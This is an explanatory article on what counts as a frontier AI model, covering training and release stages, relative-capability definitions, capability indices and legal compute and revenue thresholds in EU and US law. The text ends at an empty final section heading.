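# What counts as a frontier AI model, in research and in industry

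## How a large AI model is built, tested and released

A frontier AI model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, repairing a computer program and reading a chart, whereas a narrow model, such as a chess engine, does only one. The best-known frontier models belong to the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, developed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respectively. Laboratories, lawmakers and researchers all use the term and mostly agree on this rough meaning, but they disagree about which test determines whether a model is at the frontier and at what stage of the model's life that test applies. These disagreements are hard to understand without some idea of how developers build the models and what they do with them afterwards.

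### Training

A large AI model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm sets these weights during training, instead of programmers writing rules by hand. It measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

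Pre-training is the first and usually the broadest stage. Developers gather text, code and images from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train the model on a simple task, which for text is predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The result of pre-training is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is a poor assistant because it only continues the text it receives.

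Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it on worked examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning) and let it attempt tasks, reinforcing whatever earns a good score (reinforcement learning). The score can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers alternate training and testing until the model meets their specification. Earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but since the start of 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

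Inference means running a finished model, and inference compute is the computation the model uses each time it answers a question or works on a task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which takes more computation and tends to help with mathematics, code and science. A model's score therefore depends partly on how much computation the tester allows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists a score of 49.1% for the model on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 at the "xhigh" effort setting. It lists 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the same test at "medium" effort, so part of the gap may come from the different settings.

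Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of them that went into training a model. The totals are hard to picture. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a thousand million million. It would need a little over 300 years to get through 10^25 FLOP, a figure at which one European legal threshold sits, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need under twelve days. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar in print, measures the speed of a chip and not the size of a training run.)

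Capability is harder to measure than computation. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark no longer separates the best models from the rest once every good model scores near the top. Leading models came to score above 90% on MMLU, for example, a set of exam questions at roughly undergraduate level. Benchmark questions also sometimes end up in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more persistent problem, the "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests before release than in real work because the tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into a single scale, called a capability index. This reduces the effect of any one test's peculiarities, but the index still doesn't measure abilities that all the benchmarks leave out.

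### From the first version to retirement

To make a product, developers combine one or more models with an interface, web access, filters and other software. The combination is called an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. An AI agent is a system whose added software lets the model plan, use tools and carry out a long task with little supervision.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, went through most of the stages between training and retirement within a few months, and the company documented them in some detail. *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's training and tests, describes pre-training on a mixture of public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, followed by substantial post-training. The company saved snapshots of the unfinished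 model. It also kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and trained refusals that developers add to prevent misuse. Testers need such a version to find out what the model can do without them. Even at this early stage, the model exists in several versions with different abilities.

Anthropic began testing Mythos Preview before training was over. Early signs of strong capability worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to give assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, including ordinary product engineering and work that helps to study and test AI models. For the next model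 in the line, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists internal uses such as translating safety-test prompts, making a small change to a coding product and repairing a testing pipeline. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies, to look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons. The public usually learns little about this stage.

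On 7 April Anthropic announced a limited release, in which only selected outside organisations that maintain important software could use the model, and only for cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability equally useful to attackers and to the people who repair the flaws. Anthropic added that its own safety policy had not required it to hold the model back. The decision concerned only this model, and another company might have decided differently.

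Mythos Preview never reached general release, when any customer can get access, but a newer model did. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, is available to vetted partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen for requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic reported in its launch post that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover. On hacking tests, however, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than Fable 5 on tasks such as writing exploits, so the model's measured capability depends on which configuration is tested.

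Customers at this stage want finished work. According to the same post, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 during early testing to convert a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The example shows the kind of work buyers pay for, but it is a customer's account in a seller's announcement, and one success is little evidence of how often such jobs succeed.

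Cheaper successors follow quickly. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic charges $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, under half of what it charged for Mythos Preview. Anthropic told its existing partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For most everyday work, Anthropic recommends that customers start with Claude Opus 5.5 rather than the model it sells as its most capable for technical fields.

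Prices also fall through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can cost very little; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself advance the best capabilities, but it does spread them, sometimes to competitors. Fable 5's safeguards also check for distillation attempts.

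Eventually the developer switches the model off. Anthropic has explained that the cost of keeping old models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and new models need the capacity. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for software developers, sorts models into active, legacy, deprecated and retired. A deprecated model still works, but the company no longer recommends it and names a replacement. After retirement, requests to it fail. OpenAI sorts its models into active, deprecated and shutdown. Claude Opus 4, whose technical name carries the date 14 May 2025, stopped working on Anthropic's own platform about thirteen months later, on 15 June 2026. Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing it and the same day its successor appeared, but has not yet set a retirement date.

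A developer can also withdraw a model from one product and keep it in another. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month but keep it available for the time being through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before and brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work. When a model is withdrawn, researchers can no longer rerun old comparisons that used it. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone may download the weights and the developer cannot recall them.

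### How "frontier" entered policy

The word "frontier" moved from AI research into policy in July 2023. Early that month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed special rules for "frontier AI" models, which it defined by the severe dangers they could pose. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some worked for companies the rules would bind. They wanted governments to intervene during development, at deployment and afterward. They reasoned in part that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, so a check at the point of sale can come too late. They conceded that their definition was not precise enough for regulators to use.

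On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. The announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models by comparison with the most advanced existing ones and opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" them. Read literally, this excluded a laboratory that built such a model but never released it. Confino's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members ...* (*Fortune*, 2023) described the forum as a trade organisation that meant to help shape regulation. The forum now states that it does no lobbying. Within months, the British government was using the term for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The term came into general use within a year and had at least two different definitions from the first month.

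Two older terms, "foundation model" and "general-purpose model", overlap with "frontier model". Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and others can adapt it to a wide range of uses. According to Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, "foundation model" emphasizes a model's place in the supply chain as the base for other products, "general-purpose" emphasizes the breadth of what it can do, and "frontier" emphasizes its standing relative to other models. A foundation model remains one as it ages, but after five years it is almost certainly no longer a frontier model.

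The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a much larger group than frontier models, and avoids the word "frontier". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, notes that the European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it generates text, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute at which the Act presumes "systemic risk". General-purpose models with systemic risk are the nearest European equivalent to frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term "general-purpose AI" in 2023 because legislators were already using it in their own sense.

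### The research frontier and the industry frontier

Most of the argument over definitions is about whether to judge a model by comparison with the best models, by training compute, or by danger. The model's stage, from development to release, gets less attention but can change the answer just as much. The research frontier consists of the most capable models and results that any laboratory has achieved, released or not, even if a result came only once and at great expense. The industry frontier consists of the most capable systems that customers can buy and use in regular work. These terms are not an established pair in the literature, but the distinction comes up constantly, for instance whenever a laboratory announces a result from a model that nobody outside can try.

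"Research" here means a stage of development, not universities, few of which could pay for a training run of the size described above. A developer uses a research-stage model for experiments or internal work and does not offer it as a regular product. A production-stage model is one the developer sells or publishes and maintains for its users. The same company often has both. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff were working with Mythos Preview, while the best Anthropic model that ordinary customers could buy was Claude Opus 4.6. From April, some outside organisations also used Mythos Preview for real defensive work, under restrictions, but Anthropic did not offer it to the general public, which puts the model somewhere between the two stages. Whether Opus 4.6 was still at the frontier that spring depends on whether the comparison includes a model that ordinary customers could not buy.

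## Defining the frontier by how a model compares with the best

The term "frontier model" already implies a rough comparison, and the simplest way to make it exact is to measure each model against the best ones of its day. The bar then rises as models improve, and nobody has to decide how much compute or skill is enough. A fixed level can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls GPT-4, released in March 2023, the first genuinely frontier model in its main dataset. GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model on Epoch's list from 2025 or later scores higher, including gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI gives away. A rule based on GPT-4's level would now cover nearly every model, and lawmakers would have to keep rewriting it.

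Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies, that what a model can do bears more directly on the harm it might cause than the money or computing power used to build it. Other things equal, the most capable systems are also the ones people understand least, because they are new. Anyone with limited time for inspections therefore has reason to want a definition that picks out the strongest current models.

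### Three ways to word the comparison

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to a set of voluntary safety promises at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". (The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in very similar words.) Taken literally, this excludes a model even slightly worse than the leader. Since the promises apply only to frontier models and systems, a company whose models are all slightly worse has promised very little. This was a real possibility on Epoch's figures, where OpenAI's GPT-4o, released eight days before the announcement, scores about 129, and the best listed model from another signatory,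 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scores 112. The promises may have been meant to take effect once such companies caught up, but the wording doesn't make this clear. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, so a model can be at the frontier before anyone outside the company has used it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, uses a looser test to decide who may join. A general-purpose model counts if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". This excludes recent models, models with only a limited release and models still inside a laboratory from the comparison group. The candidate itself need not have been released. It can qualify on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a general-purpose model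 with mediocre benchmark scores might still qualify because of its hacking ability. The Forum gives no figure for how widely the comparison models must be deployed, or for how many benchmarks the candidate must outperform them on.

The Forum's test also determines how long a model stays at the frontier. If a company releases the world's best model in January and a rival releases a better one in April, the January model stays at the frontier for fifteen months, until the rival's model has been out for a year. The Forum acknowledges that its definition is wider than the current state of the art, and says it wanted to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. That is a sensible reason for a membership rule, but it makes the definition less useful for identifying the most capable models.

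Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". They describe this as similar to the Forum's test, except that theirs covers whole systems as well as models. The two tests normally give almost the same answer. If the best model is always on general sale, then the best model that has been out for a year is also the state of the art of a year ago, and both tests use its score as the threshold.

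### When the best models stay unreleased

The agreement ends if companies stop releasing their best models. Suppose the best model anywhere scores 170 on some index and is on general sale. After that, the leading companies keep every better model for internal use, and those models improve by 14 points a year, as before.

| Years since the last wide release | Best model anywhere | Forum's bar | Auditing bar if unreleased models count | Auditing bar if only released models count |
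|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| 1 | 184 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| 2 | 198 | 170 | 184 | 170 |
| 3 | 212 | 170 | 198 | 170 |

After two years, a smaller company with a model that scores 175 passes the Forum's test, because no model that has been on general sale for a year scores higher. More companies pass as their models' scores rise above 170, although none of them is narrowing the gap with the leaders. The same model fails the auditing test by nine points if unreleased models count as part of the state of the art.

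Brundage and colleagues do not specify in their definition whether unreleased models count, but the rest of their paper suggests that they should. They want audits to cover internal deployment because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. But outsiders cannot run benchmarks on a model they cannot use, so the smaller company could not tell whether it was still at the frontier without access to the leading companies' private results.

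Claude Mythos Preview, which never reached general release, makes the scenario more plausible. On a natural reading, it will never enter the Forum's comparison group, however capable it was. But an auditor who counted unreleased models would have had to include it from the start.

### How a capability index works

Both tests require a measure of how far apart two models are. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a capability index suits these tests better than any single benchmark. Epoch's own index uses a method that resembles item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues for using such methods on AI, since a model's average accuracy on a set of questions reveals little about how its abilities carry over to anything beyond those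 questions.

Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As models get stronger, the score rises along an S-shaped curve, and a larger slope makes the curve steeper. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly to find the values that best reproduce models' actual scores, rather than setting benchmark difficulty by hand.

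Models that took more than one test make it possible to join the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88% on the old one, while Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50% on a new, harder one. The formula then puts Y two units above X and Z two units above Y, so Z is four units above X although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 98% on the old benchmark, and that a model two units stronger than Z would score 99.8%. The old benchmark is saturated at that level, because the same two-unit gap that separated X from Y by 38 percentage points now changes the score by less than two.

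Epoch then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Equal gaps between scores should represent equal gains, though a score means nothing by itself. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch puts the total number of benchmarks at 41 in an overview, while Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, now puts it above 50.

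Epoch acknowledges weaknesses in the index. Developers can train towards particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes their models look closer to the leaders than they are. Some scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and DeepMind researchers helped to write it, but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently. Old scores also change slightly whenever Epoch adds data and refits the whole scale.

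### What "a year behind" means in points

Globaia gives the record score in November 2026 as 174. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a model one year behind the record would score about 160.

Comparing dates gives a different answer. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in late November 2025 with a score of 153, and before its release on 18 November the record was about 150. A model that scores 155 today is better than anything Epoch had scored a year ago, so it is less than a year behind by date, even though it falls five points short of a bar of 160.

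The two answers differ because the newest record lies well above the trend. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data from before the autumn, gave about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from roughly 164 to 174. Subtracting an average year's progress from such a record sets the threshold too high. Refitting may also account for some of the gap, since the 174 is from a later version of the scale than the 153. GPT-4 is at 122 on Globaia's chart but 126 in Epoch's September data. The historical record is the better guide because the auditing definition is about a lag in time; subtraction is a shortcut that works when the leader is near the trend. The choice affects some two dozen models in Epoch's September data that lie between 153 and 160, including the best at that date from Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta.

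Even an agreed bar leaves some uncertainty. The three highest scores in the September data, for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5, are all close to 162, and each has a 90% interval of about three points either way. At 14 points a year, three points is about two and a half months of progress. The pace of progress also depends on the measure. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures and found one on three of them. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, where progress had been steady throughout. Epoch had only about a year of older data for that test, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, a model that is a year behind on one measure may be more or less than a year behind on another.

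Brundage and colleagues raise another problem with time limits, which is that they would cover very few systems if progress slowed down and a great many if it sped up. With the leader at 174 and progress of 14 points a year, a one-year limit puts the bar at 160, so a model at 165 is in scope. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the bar would be 168 and the same model would be out of scope. A defender could reply that this is partly intended. If frontier models are singled out because people don't yet understand them, a level of capability that has been around for a year is less of a worry, however close it is to the top.

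### Different leaders and different test setups

A single scale hides differences in what models are good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's model first overall at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the next generation on a separate index, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra still led in robotics, in building interactive 3D scenes and on a test of scientific research work. Even OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than Fable 5.2 in robotics, with 78 against 75.

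Nine days later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own suite of 206 tasks but judged it bad at software engineering. Which model ranks first depends a good deal on who chooses the tasks. They picked eleven fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

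This is a serious problem for the Seoul wording, which requires a frontier model to match the capabilities of the most advanced models. If each of the two leaders is behind the other at something, a strict reader could conclude that neither qualifies. Allowing a margin of a year mostly solves this, because two models a few points apart will normally both be well above the bar. It doesn't help with a model trained on a special kind of data, which might be dangerous in its own field and still do badly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues concede that their definition leaves such a model out, and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could include it. The Forum partly addresses this gap by letting models qualify through high-risk assessments instead, but only general-purpose models are eligible.

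Test setups can affect scores more than the differences between models do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games. To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

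In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of about $19,000. The gap was wider at medium reasoning effort, where it scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) pointed out that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapter. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

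Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the September result to the software. OpenAI had already made the opposite case in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings, which retain reasoning and condense the history, are part of OpenAI's API. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the settings on. OpenAI argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done.

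Constantin's headline goes too far. As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness plays the games, and the standard setup is as much a harness as the adapted one. But a ranking needs the same conditions for everyone, so the standard score is better for comparing models than a score from a setup adapted to one company's models. The adapted score is closer to what a customer could get from this model. The Forum's definition covers only models and doesn't specify which score to use. The auditing definition also covers systems, so it allows the higher score, but then the software around a model can determine whether the model is at the frontier.

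These problems have partial remedies. A broad index dilutes the effect of an unusual harness, which changes the result on only one benchmark out of forty or fifty. Testers can fix the harness, the reasoning effort and the budget in advance. They can also publish an adapted result next to the standard one, as ARC Prize does, and call a model borderline if its interval straddles the bar. Whether borderline models should count depends on whether needless audits are worse than letting a few dangerous systems escape a proper audit, and Brundage and colleagues expect people to disagree about that.

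Better measurement would still only establish which models are ahead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a job, or whether a model far below the best is dangerous.

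A relative rule is also awkward for the companies it binds, because they cannot know when planning a training run whether the result will be a frontier model. That depends on what their rivals have released by then, and a rival's later release can change the model's status. Brundage and colleagues accept that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which in their view helps explain why regulators have more often set thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending.

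## Defining the frontier by training compute and data

The main attraction of defining frontier models by training compute is that a company can estimate fairly accurately how much computation a training run will take by multiplying a few numbers. It can then compare the total with a statutory threshold and know before training begins whether the law will treat the result as a frontier model, regardless of what its rivals release in the meantime.

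Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for this approach mainly on the grounds that compute tracks capability. As developers put more compute into pre-training, a model's errors in predicting the next token fall predictably, a pattern researchers call a scaling law, and models with fewer errors tend to do better on useful tasks. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check how many chips a customer used without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold is hard to cheat because, although a developer can train a model to do badly on a test, cutting the compute makes the model itself weaker, at least while training methods stay the same. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26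 FLOP run, assuming optimistic prices and excluding staff and experiments.

Training compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. The link between capability and risk matters less for identifying the most capable models, so compute should be a better guide to which models are at the frontier than to how risky they are.

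### Calculating a training run

A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, explains the standard estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights takes about another 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND for the full training run.

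The formula doesn't determine how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more data. A common rule of thumb, from 2022 research at DeepMind, is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of compute. Substituting D = 20N gives C ≈ 120N², so N is about the square root of C/120.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.3 trillion | 6 trillion |
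| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |

Ten times the compute requires only about 3.2 times the data, because the rest of the increase goes into a larger model. The datasets are still enormous. At three-quarters of a word per token, 18 trillion tokens is about 14 trillion words, or 140 million books of 100,000 words each.

A law that counted tokens instead of operations would work badly because it would ignore model size. A model with one billion parameters, trained on the same 18 trillion tokens, needs only about 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute, and would be far weaker. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats dataset size and parameter count as useful backups to compute, which correlates more closely with performance and is harder to manipulate.

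Real models often depart from the rule of thumb. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 39 per parameter. Training a smaller model on more data takes extra compute but makes the model cheaper to run, which matters a lot to a company with many customers. A more detailed calculation of Llama's training compute gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the formula does. In a "mixture of experts", where each token passes through only some parts of the network, N includes only the parameters in use, so the model can be much larger than its compute suggests.

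Developers can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved, which is usually 20% to 60%. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak, they would reach the model's total in about 67 days. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods' estimates for 23 models and found an average difference of a factor of about 1.4. This is small compared with the factor of ten between the legal thresholds, but it could decide the status of a model close to one of them.

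### Data quality, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The formula counts a page of careful mathematics the same as a page of spam, but data quality can make a large difference to what a model can do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Erben and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, for about 2% more compute. This was one benchmark, however, and small models still seem less flexible than large ones across subjects. Good data can make up for a lot of compute on a particular skill, but there is less evidence that it can do so across many skills.

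Synthetic data also complicates the compute count because another model has to generate it. A recital in the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes synthetic data generation in the total. Erben and colleagues would exclude any dataset that developers could reuse for other models, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. If a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate such a dataset and 9 × 10^24 for training, the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 only if the synthetic data is counted.

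The formula is even harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models also generate long attempts during reinforcement learning, so D is no longer simply the size of a collected dataset.

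Expert advice on which compute to count changed quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Heim and his co-authors admit that they probably would not have foreseen this a year earlier.

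### The legal thresholds

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The measures set no minimum benchmark score, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is legally a frontier model even if it performs poorly.

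Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act reserves the term "high-impact capabilities" for abilities at least equal to those on record for the leading general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with such capabilities has "systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a provider may contest the presumption, and Article 52(2) lets the provider argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it has high-impact capabilities.

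A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues think companies usually know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. The law can therefore apply to a model before it exists, which would be impossible if the threshold were a benchmark score.

The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act's reliance on one-dimensional thresholds as a departure from its original, technologically neutral approach. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes testing for high-impact capabilities directly, by combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into a few underlying measures of capability. This is closer to the definition in Article 3(64), but it has the practical problems of any capability test and can only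 be run on a trained model.

The EU has had good reason to change its threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art", and Heim and Koessler read Article 3(64) as referring to a changing group of leading models, which means the threshold should change too. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because the existing threshold would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments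 had urged one.

The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the AI Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's other amendments and appears on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

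### Adding a revenue test

Under the American state measures, a developer's duties also depend on its revenue. In California, any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", but the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The New York and Illinois measures use the same amount.

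California had tried other additions first, in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, to include efficient models, any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The final version dropped that alternative and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which excluded cheaper runs. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concluded that the cost floor would change nothing in the short term, since a 10^26 run already cost more than $100 million, but Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate suggests otherwise. Training cost is also harder to establish than revenue, because it depends heavily on the price of a chip-hour, while revenue is already in a company's accounts.

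There is also a case for regulating developers instead of individual models. A large company may maintain dozens of versions, and it is often unclear when an update creates a new model. Poor security or careless testing at the company affects all of them. If the duties apply to the company, a regulator doesn't have to decide whether each version counts as a new model, and the company can't avoid the duties by training one release with slightly less compute than the threshold. Large companies can also afford the paperwork that these duties require.

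Revenue is a poor measure of capability. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales would avoid the heavier duties even if it had the best model in the world, while a large retailer would face them for training a mediocre model above the compute threshold. Because a revenue test selects companies that already earn a lot of money, it is closer to the industry frontier than to the research frontier. The state measures avoid part of this problem by also keeping the compute threshold, so revenue affects how much a frontier developer must do, not whether its model is at the frontier.

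### Fixed lines and moving lines

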